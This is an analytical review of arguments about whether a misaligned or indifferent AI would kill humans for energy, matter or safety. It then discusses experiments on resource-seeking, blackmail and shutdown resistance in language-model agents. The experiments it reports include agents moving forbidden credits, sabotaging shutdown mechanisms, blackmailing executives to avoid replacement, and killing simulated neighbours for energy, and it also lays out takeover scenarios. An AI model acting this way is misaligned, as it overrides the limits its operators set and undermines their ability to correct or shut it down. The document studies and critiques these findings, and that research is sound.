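Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us* in 2023 for readers who think an AI indifferent to humans would ignore them. He first points out that plants and animals store a lot of energy. He recalls, though he hadn't checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight supplies to a square metre in a day. He answers the objection that the Sun has far more energy by saying that the AI could harvest both. He argues that a truly indifferent AI would harvest living things whenever they contain more energy than it takes to get at them, which is the condition in his theorems with Benson-Tilsen.

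The reply is sound for a truly indifferent AI, but the energy gained would be small. By Soares's figure, burning all living things would yield about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that falls on Earth. The whole Sun gives off that much in less than half a thousandth of a second. The gain would be negligible for an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors, though it might matter to one still confined to Earth. Soares thinks even a slight head start could matter to an AI that wanted to spread across the universe, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

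The collectors themselves are a more serious danger. If an AI enclosed the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of machines that captures nearly all its light, Earth would freeze and everyone would die, even if the AI took nothing from the planet.

Soares makes a separate argument about matter, using cows and horses as examples. He says people haven't taken cows apart and made something more useful from the parts because they don't yet know how. The number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars, and many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them. A sufficiently capable AI could likewise rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment. This argument depends on a degree of control over matter that nobody has shown to be possible, and one reader objected that physics may rule out the necessary machines, however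 intelligent their designer. Human bodies are also a tiny share of the available matter, so an indifferent AI would use them only if it were thorough in gathering material.

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied to Soares that waste from rapid industrial growth was a much more important and plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He argued that an AI that expanded its industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat even if it needed nothing that people own.

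Waste heat from an indifferent AI's machines could be enough to make Earth unlivable for humans. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 20 trillion watts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If machines on Earth released a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, from fusion reactors for example, a rough calculation suggests that the surface would warm by about 7°C even without any feedbacks. That is 600 times today's energy use, and an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach it in a little over nine years. This would not require nanotechnology or a shell around the Sun. People would see it happening and have some time to respond, if they still had the power to do so.

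Soares's remaining reason is that people might build a rival superintelligence, so the AI would want to remove the threat. He thinks it would be easier for the AI to take them apart than to watch them all closely enough to prevent this. Another participant in the discussion, however, argued that several superintelligent guards for every human would not use much energy compared with the humans' own bodies. If so, an AI that already ran the world would have enough energy to let people live under guard. A weaker AI in the middle of a takeover might not have guards to spare.

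### Earth's share of the Sun

People who want AI developed as fast as possible, some of whom call themselves effective accelerationists, often say that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. The arithmetic seems to support this. Earth has a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres, so it blocks a disc of sunlight of area π*r*². At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, which is about 150 billion metres, the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth therefore receives *r*²/4*d*² of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that built a Dyson sphere could leave a gap for Earth and still collect 99.99999995% of the Sun's output.

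Yudkowsky answered the argument that a superintelligence could easily spare Earth's sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay that MIRI republished from his Twitter posts. He compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, which is $77.18. Arnault wouldn't miss the money, but that doesn't give him a reason to send it to you. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it would have a reason to leave the gap only if it valued something on Earth.

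Yudkowsky also argues that the size of the solar system is irrelevant even if the AI does care about people, because it could keep them alive with the sunlight that reaches Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about five millionths of that sunlight. Growing food takes much more sunlight than bodies use, but Earth still receives plenty. What matters is whether the AI wants to keep people alive, and having more sunlight to spare would not make it want to.

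The usual argument that people could buy the sunlight relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

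The sums are correct, but they depend on the Sylvanians continuing to live on their own land. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's land without loss and save two hours by baking there itself, it would be better off without the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky's historical cases are horses, whose work became worth less than their hay, and the native peoples of the Americas, whose land was often worth more to Europeans than trade with them was. Comparative advantage implies that people will have something to sell to an AI, but not that they can sell it for enough to buy their food.

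This argument assumes that an AI would want all the sunlight it could get, rather than take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky's simplest defense of the assumption is that if a company built an AI that went off into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies want systems that persist with hard problems, such as curing cancer, and he argues that training for harder problems produces, by default, systems that try harder. This is a good reason to expect AI to be persistent but a weaker reason to expect it to be insatiable, since a system could work tirelessly at each task and want nothing once the task was done.

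He also has two technical answers. A lazy AI might build an energetic one to do its work, since that could take the least effort. And if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one of them is probably open-ended, so that the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more energy. That one want would be enough to make it build the Dyson sphere.

### How little concern would be enough

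The jumble of wants also supports the opposing argument, that an AI would leave humans enough to live on. If an AI has a hundred wants that nobody planned, one of them might well concern the people who made it, and even a weak one could be enough. A reader of the essay's LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accepted that superintelligences which don't care about us would not spare the sunlight, but it is harder to establish that they wouldn't care at all.

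Christiano had made this point in his 2023 reply to Soares. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion, or even one in a trillion. He thought keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month, or by hours or days if things moved as fast as MIRI expected. So even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the gain in resources. An AI that valued human survival at a millionth of everything it could achieve would give up a thousandth of that millionth, or less, to keep humans alive.

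He pointed out that humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its resources (about $100 a year) on protecting the environment and preventing the deaths of strangers. He found it hard to imagine a model of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care even this much about the civilisation that created it. He also mentioned more unusual reasons for an AI to be kind, such as possible trade with distant civilisations that would like us to survive.

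Yudkowsky gives a partial answer in his later essay. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 items, he would buy fewer than three billion of them, and many more exist. A random small preference is therefore very unlikely to be for human survival. But an AI trained on human writing doesn't acquire its preferences at random from everything conceivable. People are the main subject of its training data, so a preference involving them is much more likely than one about a particular asteroid.

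But an AI that cares about "something to do with" humans may still not keep them alive. Soares called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but he expected it to build an improved version instead of keeping the originals. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature and end up redesigning it so that wild animals no longer suffer. He therefore thinks that getting an AI to care about us even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to share our values fully. Christiano's argument is strongest if a poor attempt to instill concern for humans still leaves a little of that concern, and it fails if the attempt produces concern for something else.

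Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, and objected to treating it as 99%. He thought the most likely cause of death was powerful AIs fighting one another. Taking a few days longer to expand would barely matter to a united AI civilisation, but it could make an AI lose a war, so a combatant might seize farmland or power stations from people who would otherwise have been safe. He also thought that a weak AI might kill many people while taking over, and that an AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre. He considered it possible, but less likely than any of these, that an AI would kill everyone for resources out of pure indifference.

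In Christiano's main scenario, AIs still acquire resources, but they do so because they have rivals. Bostrom had expected competition to make expansion less worthwhile, but Christiano shows why competition might also lead someone to attempt it. Soares replied that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the thread, made a very rough estimate that if a misaligned AI took over, there was a 50% chance it would kill more than 99% of people. He later lowered this to perhaps 20%. He was puzzled that Soares insisted on a claim so sensitive to unpredictable details. Soares said that his critics had read the claim too broadly. He was arguing only that an utterly indifferent AI would kill us, and had left the case for utter indifference to other writings. That defence is fair to the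 post, but it means that nobody should cite the post as showing that extinction is likely.

### Contracts with an AI

If an AI can't be relied on to care about people, people may still be able to give it a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law instead gives it a reason to fight. An AI is its developer's property, and if its goals overlap only 40% with the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off and use one whose goals overlap 80%. The AI therefore has reason to resist, its resistance alarms people, and each side ends up with reason to strike first.

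They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that peace is worth 3 to each side and a war in which both attack is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the victim with 0. Attacking therefore gets a side 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks.

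Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People could then promise an AI some computing power in return for, say, a cure for a deadly cancer, and a court could hold both to the deal. Many small bargains like this would each leave both sides a little better off, and the prospect of losing all future bargains would make war unattractive. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein also argue that threatening the AI with punishment won't help, because it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough, because people could take it back later and it would make the AI better off only by making people worse off.

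In the example, if trade adds 5 to the value of peace, each side gets 8 when both stay peaceful and only 4 by attacking a peaceful partner. War is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by fighting (1) than by not fighting (0). Trade makes peace stable between parties that trust each other to prefer it, but trade alone doesn't establish that trust.

Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) that an AI without legal rights is at the mercy of whoever controls it, so it has reason to hide any goals they might dislike. He thinks it might also feel compelled to act first, with catastrophic results for people, even if its goals were harmless. With legal freedom, it could pursue those goals openly.

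Both proposals deal with threat removal better than with side-effect harm. A pi machine that owned its own computers and could go to court to keep them running would have much less reason to disable its engineers. But it would have just as much use for farmland, and it could now buy the land. The robots in Critch and Tsimerman's story also had legal rights, and people starved there largely because growing food was no longer profitable. Salib and Goldstein hope that people will still have something to sell, because an AI's time may become so valuable that it leaves lesser tasks to humans. This again relies on comparative advantage, which doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on.

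Barnett also argues that an AI which no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. It doesn't need to coerce them into working, and if its goals are limited, the little they consume is hardly worth fighting over. The economist Henry Thompson (2025) instead models a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as possible, and finds that it would often stop short of taking everything. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition limits what each AI takes from them. If one AI rules everyone, it has an "encompassing interest" in what they produce, much as a settled ruler may prefer taxing farmers to plundering them. But a ruler taxes farmers because he can't get more from the land without them. If people produce 10 from a piece of land and an AI could produce 20 there on its own, the AI would gain more by taking the land than by taxing people at 100%.

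### When the AI stops needing people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models when trade with an indifferent AI would protect people. He compares peace with life before AI, rather than with war as others mostly had, because a bargain can leave both sides better off than fighting would and still leave the weaker one worse off than if they had never met. For example, someone might give a mugger half his money to avoid a beating.

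The model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI. If people get at least the share needed to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure, the AI works at full productivity. If they get less, the AI produces a fraction θ of what it otherwise would from the same resources. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence, which ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

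The human payoff from a share *x* of all resources is 1 − *e*^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are when humans use them. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1. If AI raises *s* to 10, people need a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. Suppose that sustaining their labour takes a fifth of all resources, and that the AI can produce 100 units of whatever it wants if it has all the resources and works at full productivity.

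| AI's independence (θ) | Its output if people get nothing | Its output if people get a fifth | Better for an indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | Supporting people |
| 0.7 | 70 | 80 | Supporting people |
| 0.85 | 85 | 80 | Taking everything |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | Taking everything |

Exchange can protect people here only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.8. In general, θ must be less than 1 minus the larger of the share that sustains human labour and the share that restores people's former standard of living. A tenth would let people live as well as before, but it would not keep them working, so an AI that needs their work would gain nothing by leaving them only that much. The AI's capability doesn't affect this condition, because an AI ten times as productive would have ten times the output in every row and make the same choices.

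Being below the limit makes a good bargain possible but doesn't ensure one. If sustaining human labour took only a twentieth of resources, an AI with overwhelming bargaining power would give people that twentieth and nothing more, as long as they would do even worse by refusing. Their payoff would be about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. Mohseni shows that competition between AIs can raise what people get, but never above 1 − θ, the share of output that people's cooperation adds. This limits the protection people could get from Thompson's rival superintelligences. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another, so any leverage belongs to those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere.

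Once the AI is fully independent, it loses 10 units of output out of 100 by leaving people a tenth of resources, and gets nothing in return. It will do so only if it would lose more than 10 units in a conflict. If its capability then rises to 1,000 while people can still do only 15 units of damage, it would leave them less than 1.5% of the resources, because the damage would be only 1.5% of its output. The model treats people's ability to do damage as fixed, so it doesn't cover the possibility that an AI they could hurt badly would also have a reason to disarm them first.

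Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their argument that trade would restrain AIs. Those systems may need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them. He thinks the same problem affects hopes that law alone will protect people, such as the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that they could live on income from property under laws that AIs also accept. Somebody has to enforce those laws once people can't, and if another AI does it, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them.

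Both sides cite examples from biology. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI would be more likely to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them than to wipe them out, citing the many species that benefit one another. Mohseni replies to arguments of this kind with the example of *Monocercomonoides*, a microbe whose ancestors relied on mitochondria, as nearly all complex cells do. The microbe acquired another way to do the mitochondria's essential work and lost them.

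### How much rests on insatiable goals

An AI that neither needs nor fears people will leave them enough to live on only if it cares about them. In Mohseni's model, the AI's score is a weighted average of its own output and the human payoff, and he calls the weight on the human payoff the AI's alignment. If the AI has overwhelming bargaining power, it leaves people enough only when this weight exceeds κ/(κ + *s*/*e*), where κ is the AI's capability and *e* is about 2.72. When *s* is 10, the threshold is about 96% for a κ of 100 and 99.96% for a κ of 10,000. Mohseni warns that exact figures like these depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs.

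Christiano thought almost any concern for people would be enough, and this result seems to contradict him largely because it assumes people need much more. With *s* at 10, they need a tenth of all resources, and a fully independent AI must value them very highly to give up that much. If they needed only a billionth, *s* would be a billion, and the formula would require a weight of about 0.003% at the same capability of 10,000. Mohseni tested thousands of combinations of assumptions, but in all of them people needed at least 1% of resources. His figures therefore describe an AI that shares a planet with us better than one that has a star to itself. To reach the second situation, people would first have to survive the early years, when the AI has the most use for Earth.

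Mohseni accepts that, with growth, supporting people could take few resources, but argues that people's needs for land, food and energy can shrink only so far, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. His claim that near-perfect alignment would be necessary depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. This premise holds that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it puts on one more unit of resources grows without limit compared with what that unit is worth to people struggling to regain their old standard of living. He supports part of the premise with arguments from Omohundro, Bostrom, and Turner and colleagues, and assumes the rest.

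He also assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain harder and be able to hurt them more, while the harm people can do to it will shrink relative to its output. He states these assumptions openly and they are plausible, but the model doesn't prove them. If new kinds of work for humans keep appearing, for instance, AI might never become fully independent of people.

Barnett's point is partly right. Mohseni agrees that if an AI can get all it wants without taking anything people have, they lose nothing when it stops dealing with them. He also agrees that an AI with a limited goal would give up little to satisfy people who care only about consumption. But an AI could harm people without declaring war, by outbidding them for land and energy. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at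 everything, but makes an exception for a world in which turning energy into computing is so profitable that it pays to let humans starve. And if people value being able to correct the AI, which is closer to what disempowerment would take away, then even an AI with modest goals must care enough to accept correction.

An AI that cares about people has to keep caring as developers copy, modify and replace it. Mohseni supposes that versions which keep more resources for themselves spread faster. If caring versions leave people a tenth of their resources, they keep a tenth less than selfish versions that leave nothing. Inspectors who catch 20% of the selfish versions and take 40% of their resources impose an average loss of only 8%, so the selfish versions still spread. If the inspectors catch 30%, the average loss is 12%, and rare selfish versions die out. When the inspectors are drawn from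 the same AIs, inspection works only while selfish versions are rare. With these figures, selfish versions take over once they exceed a sixth of the population.

In the tests with thousands of combinations, near-perfect alignment was necessary in about 42% of cases when the value the AI got from resources grew with its capability, and in none when it didn't. Both figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so neither is a probability.

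## Experiments on resource-seeking in language models

Mohseni's result depends on whether an AI keeps finding uses for more resources as it becomes more capable. Researchers can't test this on a superintelligence, but they can test versions of it on language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Developers increasingly set these models up as agents that can run commands, read files and operate other software. These agents sometimes have the chance to take money, computing power or data that nobody gave them, and experimenters can count how often they take them.

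### Ability, inclination and self-preservation

Suppose an agent has to keep a company's online service running, and its team's budget is 500 credits short. A test of ability measures whether the agent could work out how to move credits out of another team's account. A test of inclination, which researchers also call propensity, checks whether it would do so when company policy forbids it and nobody has suggested it. In a test of self-preservation, researchers might tell the agent that a newer model will replace it and see whether it interferes. The resource argument requires both ability and inclination. Self-preservation is mostly relevant to the argument about threat removal, though an agent might also gather resources to keep itself running.

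Early tests mostly measured ability. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that early versions of GPT-4 had been ineffective at acquiring resources and copying themselves when outside testers asked them to try. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that in later tests, leading models can acquire resources, set up computing power and keep themselves running if experimenters prompt them to or give them supporting software. These results make it more plausible that a capable AI could get what it sought, but they don't show whether a model would choose a forbidden method when a permitted one was available.

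### Credits, quotas and a blocked route

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues measured inclination with seven office-style computing tasks, each of which had an official route and a shortcut. Three of the shortcuts involved resources. The agent could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval, run a job on the company's AI processors under an account with a larger quota, or draw on a restricted reserve so that an audit would pass. The shortcuts in the other four tasks involved overriding maintenance controls, tampering with shutdown controls or leaving hidden notes for the agent's future sessions.

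Ten models attempted the tasks, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program inspected the files and accounts afterwards, so the results didn't depend on what the models wrote about their motives.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and of those three only the credit transfer is about resources. The 5.1% is also not a rate of disobedience, because two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut. The percentages in the paper imply the following counts:

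| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Forbidden, with a sign that someone is watching | 6 |
| Policy vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, success described as critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, success critical and the agent's existence at stake | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions that permitted the shortcut. The agents used it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. This is good evidence that the agents took the shortcut because it was useful, as Omohundro would have predicted. Telling the agents that the stakes were high made no difference.

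Blocking the official route had the largest effect. In one such run, GLM-5.1, a model from Z.ai, scaled down the team's services, was still 500 credits short, and took exactly 500 from another team, noting that finance could sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A later audit confirmed 83 of the 86 shortcuts, and in 74 of these the agent had tried the official route first. Most of the agents appeared to be trying to finish their task rather than scheming.

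Small changes to the instructions also made the agents take the shortcut less often. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three worst tasks, the agents took it in 13 of 18 runs when the official route couldn't work. Adding any one of three things reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles, a clear statement of the rule, or an approved way to record that the task was stuck.

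GLM-5.1 stopped at 500, which was all the task required. This matters for the resource argument because all seven tasks had a definite end. The experiment could therefore show that models take resources as a means to a goal, but not that they would keep taking them if the goal were open-ended.

### Taking more than the task needs

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether language models would acquire more resources than a task required. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance tasks in runs of ten, 2,800 in all. A separate language model then judged whether the model being tested had done anything the task didn't call for.

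The average score for resource acquisition was 0.87%, against 0.34% for self-preservation. More than half of the resource figure comes from GPT-5-mini, which scored 3.7%; the other six models averaged about 0.4%. The category is also broad, since it includes scanning the network and collecting unnecessary data as well as hoarding. These scores come from the judge alone. Across all types of power-seeking, the judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. Some of those 40 may have been confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, tended to start the next job in the queue before it had been given instructions, and to guess what the job was.

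A low rate means little if the judge can't recognise the behaviour. To check this, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and resist termination, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. This is a sensible control, but the 100% overstates how well the test works. In the paper's table of average scores, the model gets 9.3% for overall power-seeking with the instruction and 6% without it. These averages are probably so far below 100% because they count single tasks, while the 100% counts whole runs of ten tasks. If so, the test separates a model told to seek power from an ordinary one less sharply than it seems to.

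Power-seeking was more common in harder tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. Part of the difference may be because a longer task gives an agent more chances to do something a judge would flag, but the result fits the finding that agents take forbidden shortcuts mainly when they are stuck.

Agents seem much less restrained about data. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) reports that all ten agents tested collected information outside the scope of their task, at rates ranging from 6.77% for a small Llama model to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more of their tasks also collected more data they didn't need (the rank correlation was 0.82). These rates aren't comparable with those for credits or computing power, since the definitions differ. Data is also unusual as a resource because its owner still has it after an agent has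 read it, so collecting it can deprive people of their privacy but not their food supply. The agents may simply have opened more files than they needed to. Still, if such overreach does grow with competence, it would be worth checking whether the same is true of resources that people can run out of.

### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes the experiment that looks most like the resource argument. Language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid, in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a well-known 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. Standing still uses one unit of energy and moving uses two, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. An agent can collect energy from the grid, share it, spend it on producing offspring, or kill a neighbour and take the neighbour's energy.

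In the harshest condition, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and the environment contained no other energy. GPT-4o killed the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in half. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials, although it was running out too.

The neighbour in this trial is no threat unless it attacks first, but it is a store of energy, much as people are a store of atoms in Yudkowsky's sentence. The killer also needs the energy to stay alive, so the trial can't separate resource acquisition from self-preservation. Masumori and Ikegami describe the results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which goes well beyond what they observed.

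One problem is that the instructions told every agent that it could kill others to get their energy. When an agent has nothing to collect and too little energy to reproduce, killing is one of its few remaining options. Masumori and Ikegami got similar behaviour with milder wordings, but those still gave agents the option to attack. They also found that adding one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. The same sentence ended Gemini 2.5 Flash's attacks and made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. In that case GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

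Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival-minded reasoning from human writing, which is full of it. This is plausible, but such a model would be imitating starving characters in stories rather than working out what its goal requires, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Imitation could also be dangerous, but it would depend on what the model had read, so there would be less reason to expect it in every capable system. GPT-4.1, which came out after GPT-4o, never attacked.

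In the same simulation, when energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped moving around once they had ample reserves and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o's agents kept exploring. This result is less dramatic but may matter more. Mohseni's premise of insatiable goals concerns whether an AI would ever have enough, and GPT-4.1-mini's agents behaved as though they did. However, this was a single model on a small grid, and none of the agents had a goal that more energy would have served.

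### A test set named after the paperclip maximiser

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that other researchers have since used. Its six categories are evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. Despite the paper's title, none of them is resource acquisition. Hacking and self-copying could bring an AI more computing power, but the scenarios don't measure how much of it the AI would want. A second model scores each written answer for reasoning that fits these categories, so the test doesn't measure what a model does.

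*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the scenarios to track one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through the later stages of its training. Its developers trained it first on examples of good answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that a program could verify, such as solutions to maths problems. If rewarding a system for success teaches it to seek power, the rate should rise during that last stage. The rate was 25.0% after the examples, 38.2% after the comparisons and 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, and then fell to 11.8%.

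This counts against the simple view that more reward training always means more instrumental behaviour. The numbers are shaky, however, because a single scenario changes the rate by 1.3 points, and a second judge that Alparslan and colleagues added agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak. The training also rewarded the model for solving short problems with definite answers, so the result may be weak evidence about a system rewarded for making as much money as possible over a year.

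*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) found that one short addition to the instructions could greatly change how often a model gave instrumental answers. Qwen3-30B Instruct gave them in 81.69% of cases when the addition encouraged it to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, and in 2.82% when the addition told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The 81.69% partly reflects the model following instructions, and we can't tell how often it would give instrumental answers without either addition because the paper reports no such run.

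The low figure gives some support to LeCun's argument that engineers could add whatever safeguards a machine's objective lacked. But Hoscilowicz points out that ill-intentioned users can steer a model that anyone can download just as easily in the other direction.

### Blackmail and off switches

The best-known experiments of this period provide more evidence about threat removal than about resource-seeking. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers placed models inside fictional companies. Some models learned that the company was about to replace them and resorted to blackmail. According to *Institutional AI*, models in these simulations were capable of causing a person's death. A model that blackmails an executive to avoid replacement gains no electricity, money or computing power. It acts against him because of what he can do to it, as Russell's coffee robot does when it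 presses the button.

In shutdown tests, too, models take nothing from anyone. Schlatter and colleagues (2025) gave models simple maths problems and found that some often sabotaged the mechanism that was about to turn them off. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated this behaviour and concluded that ambiguous instructions explained much of it. A model that is told to finish the problems, but not clearly told to let itself be turned off, may only be trying to finish them.

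Azarm and colleagues got a similarly puzzling result when they sent agents a security alert partway through a run, with the correct code, ordering them to abandon the task. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70% of the time because it took the alert for a trick by an outsider. Whether that refusal is alarming or commendable depends on whether the alert is real. In another test, the same model was told that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. When it stood at 69%, it went back to repair earlier tasks and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination.

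These shutdown tests are somewhat relevant to resource-seeking. Carlsmith was concerned about systems that defend the resources they have taken, and it is harder to take computers away from an agent that resists being switched off. But an agent can resist shutdown without wanting anything else, so even a high rate of resistance would not measure the inclination to take resources.

### How much an experiment can tell us

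In 2025 Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised experiments of this kind as anecdotal and short of clear hypotheses and proper controls. In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the same institute largely accept the criticism and try to do better. They describe a mistake they call circular analysis, in which researchers write a scenario that includes a threat to the model, adjust it until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and find that the misbehaviour drops. The drop is weak evidence that the model was protecting itself, because the researchers tuned the scenario with the threat in it, and almost any change would probably have reduced the misbehaviour.

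Chance alone can make a scenario seem to produce more misbehaviour than it does, and make a later change seem to reduce it. Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a scenario, ten times each, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in all of them. About five times out of six, at least one version will produce two or more cases in ten. The researcher picks that version, believes its rate is at least 20%, and finds that the rate falls to around 5% after the next change, even if that change has no effect.

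Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of their scenarios independently, across 11 settings, 23 models and more than 600,000 samples. Six features were strategic, such as whether the model faced a threat, whether its goals conflicted with people's, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, were not. The two groups of features predicted misbehaviour about equally well. The strategic features didn't matter more in more capable models, though there was some evidence that those models reacted more strongly to a conflict of goals.

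If models misbehaved mainly because they had worked out that it would benefit them, one might expect the strategic features to matter more than the rest. The comparison is a little biased against that idea, because the non-strategic group includes instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and to act independently. These had some of the largest effects, which is unsurprising because they tell the model how to behave. The researchers describe their sorting of the features as a judgement call.

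A dramatic scenario may also lead a model to continue a familiar story. Language models are trained on many stories in which a machine refuses to be switched off, and a prompt about an AI that learns it will be replaced resembles the opening of one. This may be why the highest rates come from scenarios about starving agents and corporate assistants facing replacement, and the lowest from scenarios about credit shortfalls and server maintenance. Hopman and colleagues (2026), whose realistic scenarios included resource acquisition, also found low rates, which were highly sensitive to wording that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative.

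Bias could also run the other way, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found 11 in which a model clearly said it might be in a test. In ten of those it didn't take the shortcut. They can't know how many models suspected a test without mentioning it, so their 5.1% might be too low.

An agent's goals are also hard to infer from its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model with about 20 billion parameters navigate to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it.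 It seems more likely that the model had learned to associate keys with making progress than that it had a drive to collect them, but someone who saw only the runs without a door might conclude that it had such a drive.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues made the same comparison. When they made a permitted shortcut useless, the behaviour almost disappeared. So the office agents' shortcuts look more like means to an end than the grid agent's useless keys do. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour isn't enough to identify a system's goal, because a system can fail for lack of skill or behave well while pursuing something else. They also examined the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. These results fall far short of a way to tell whether a frontier model has an open-ended goal.

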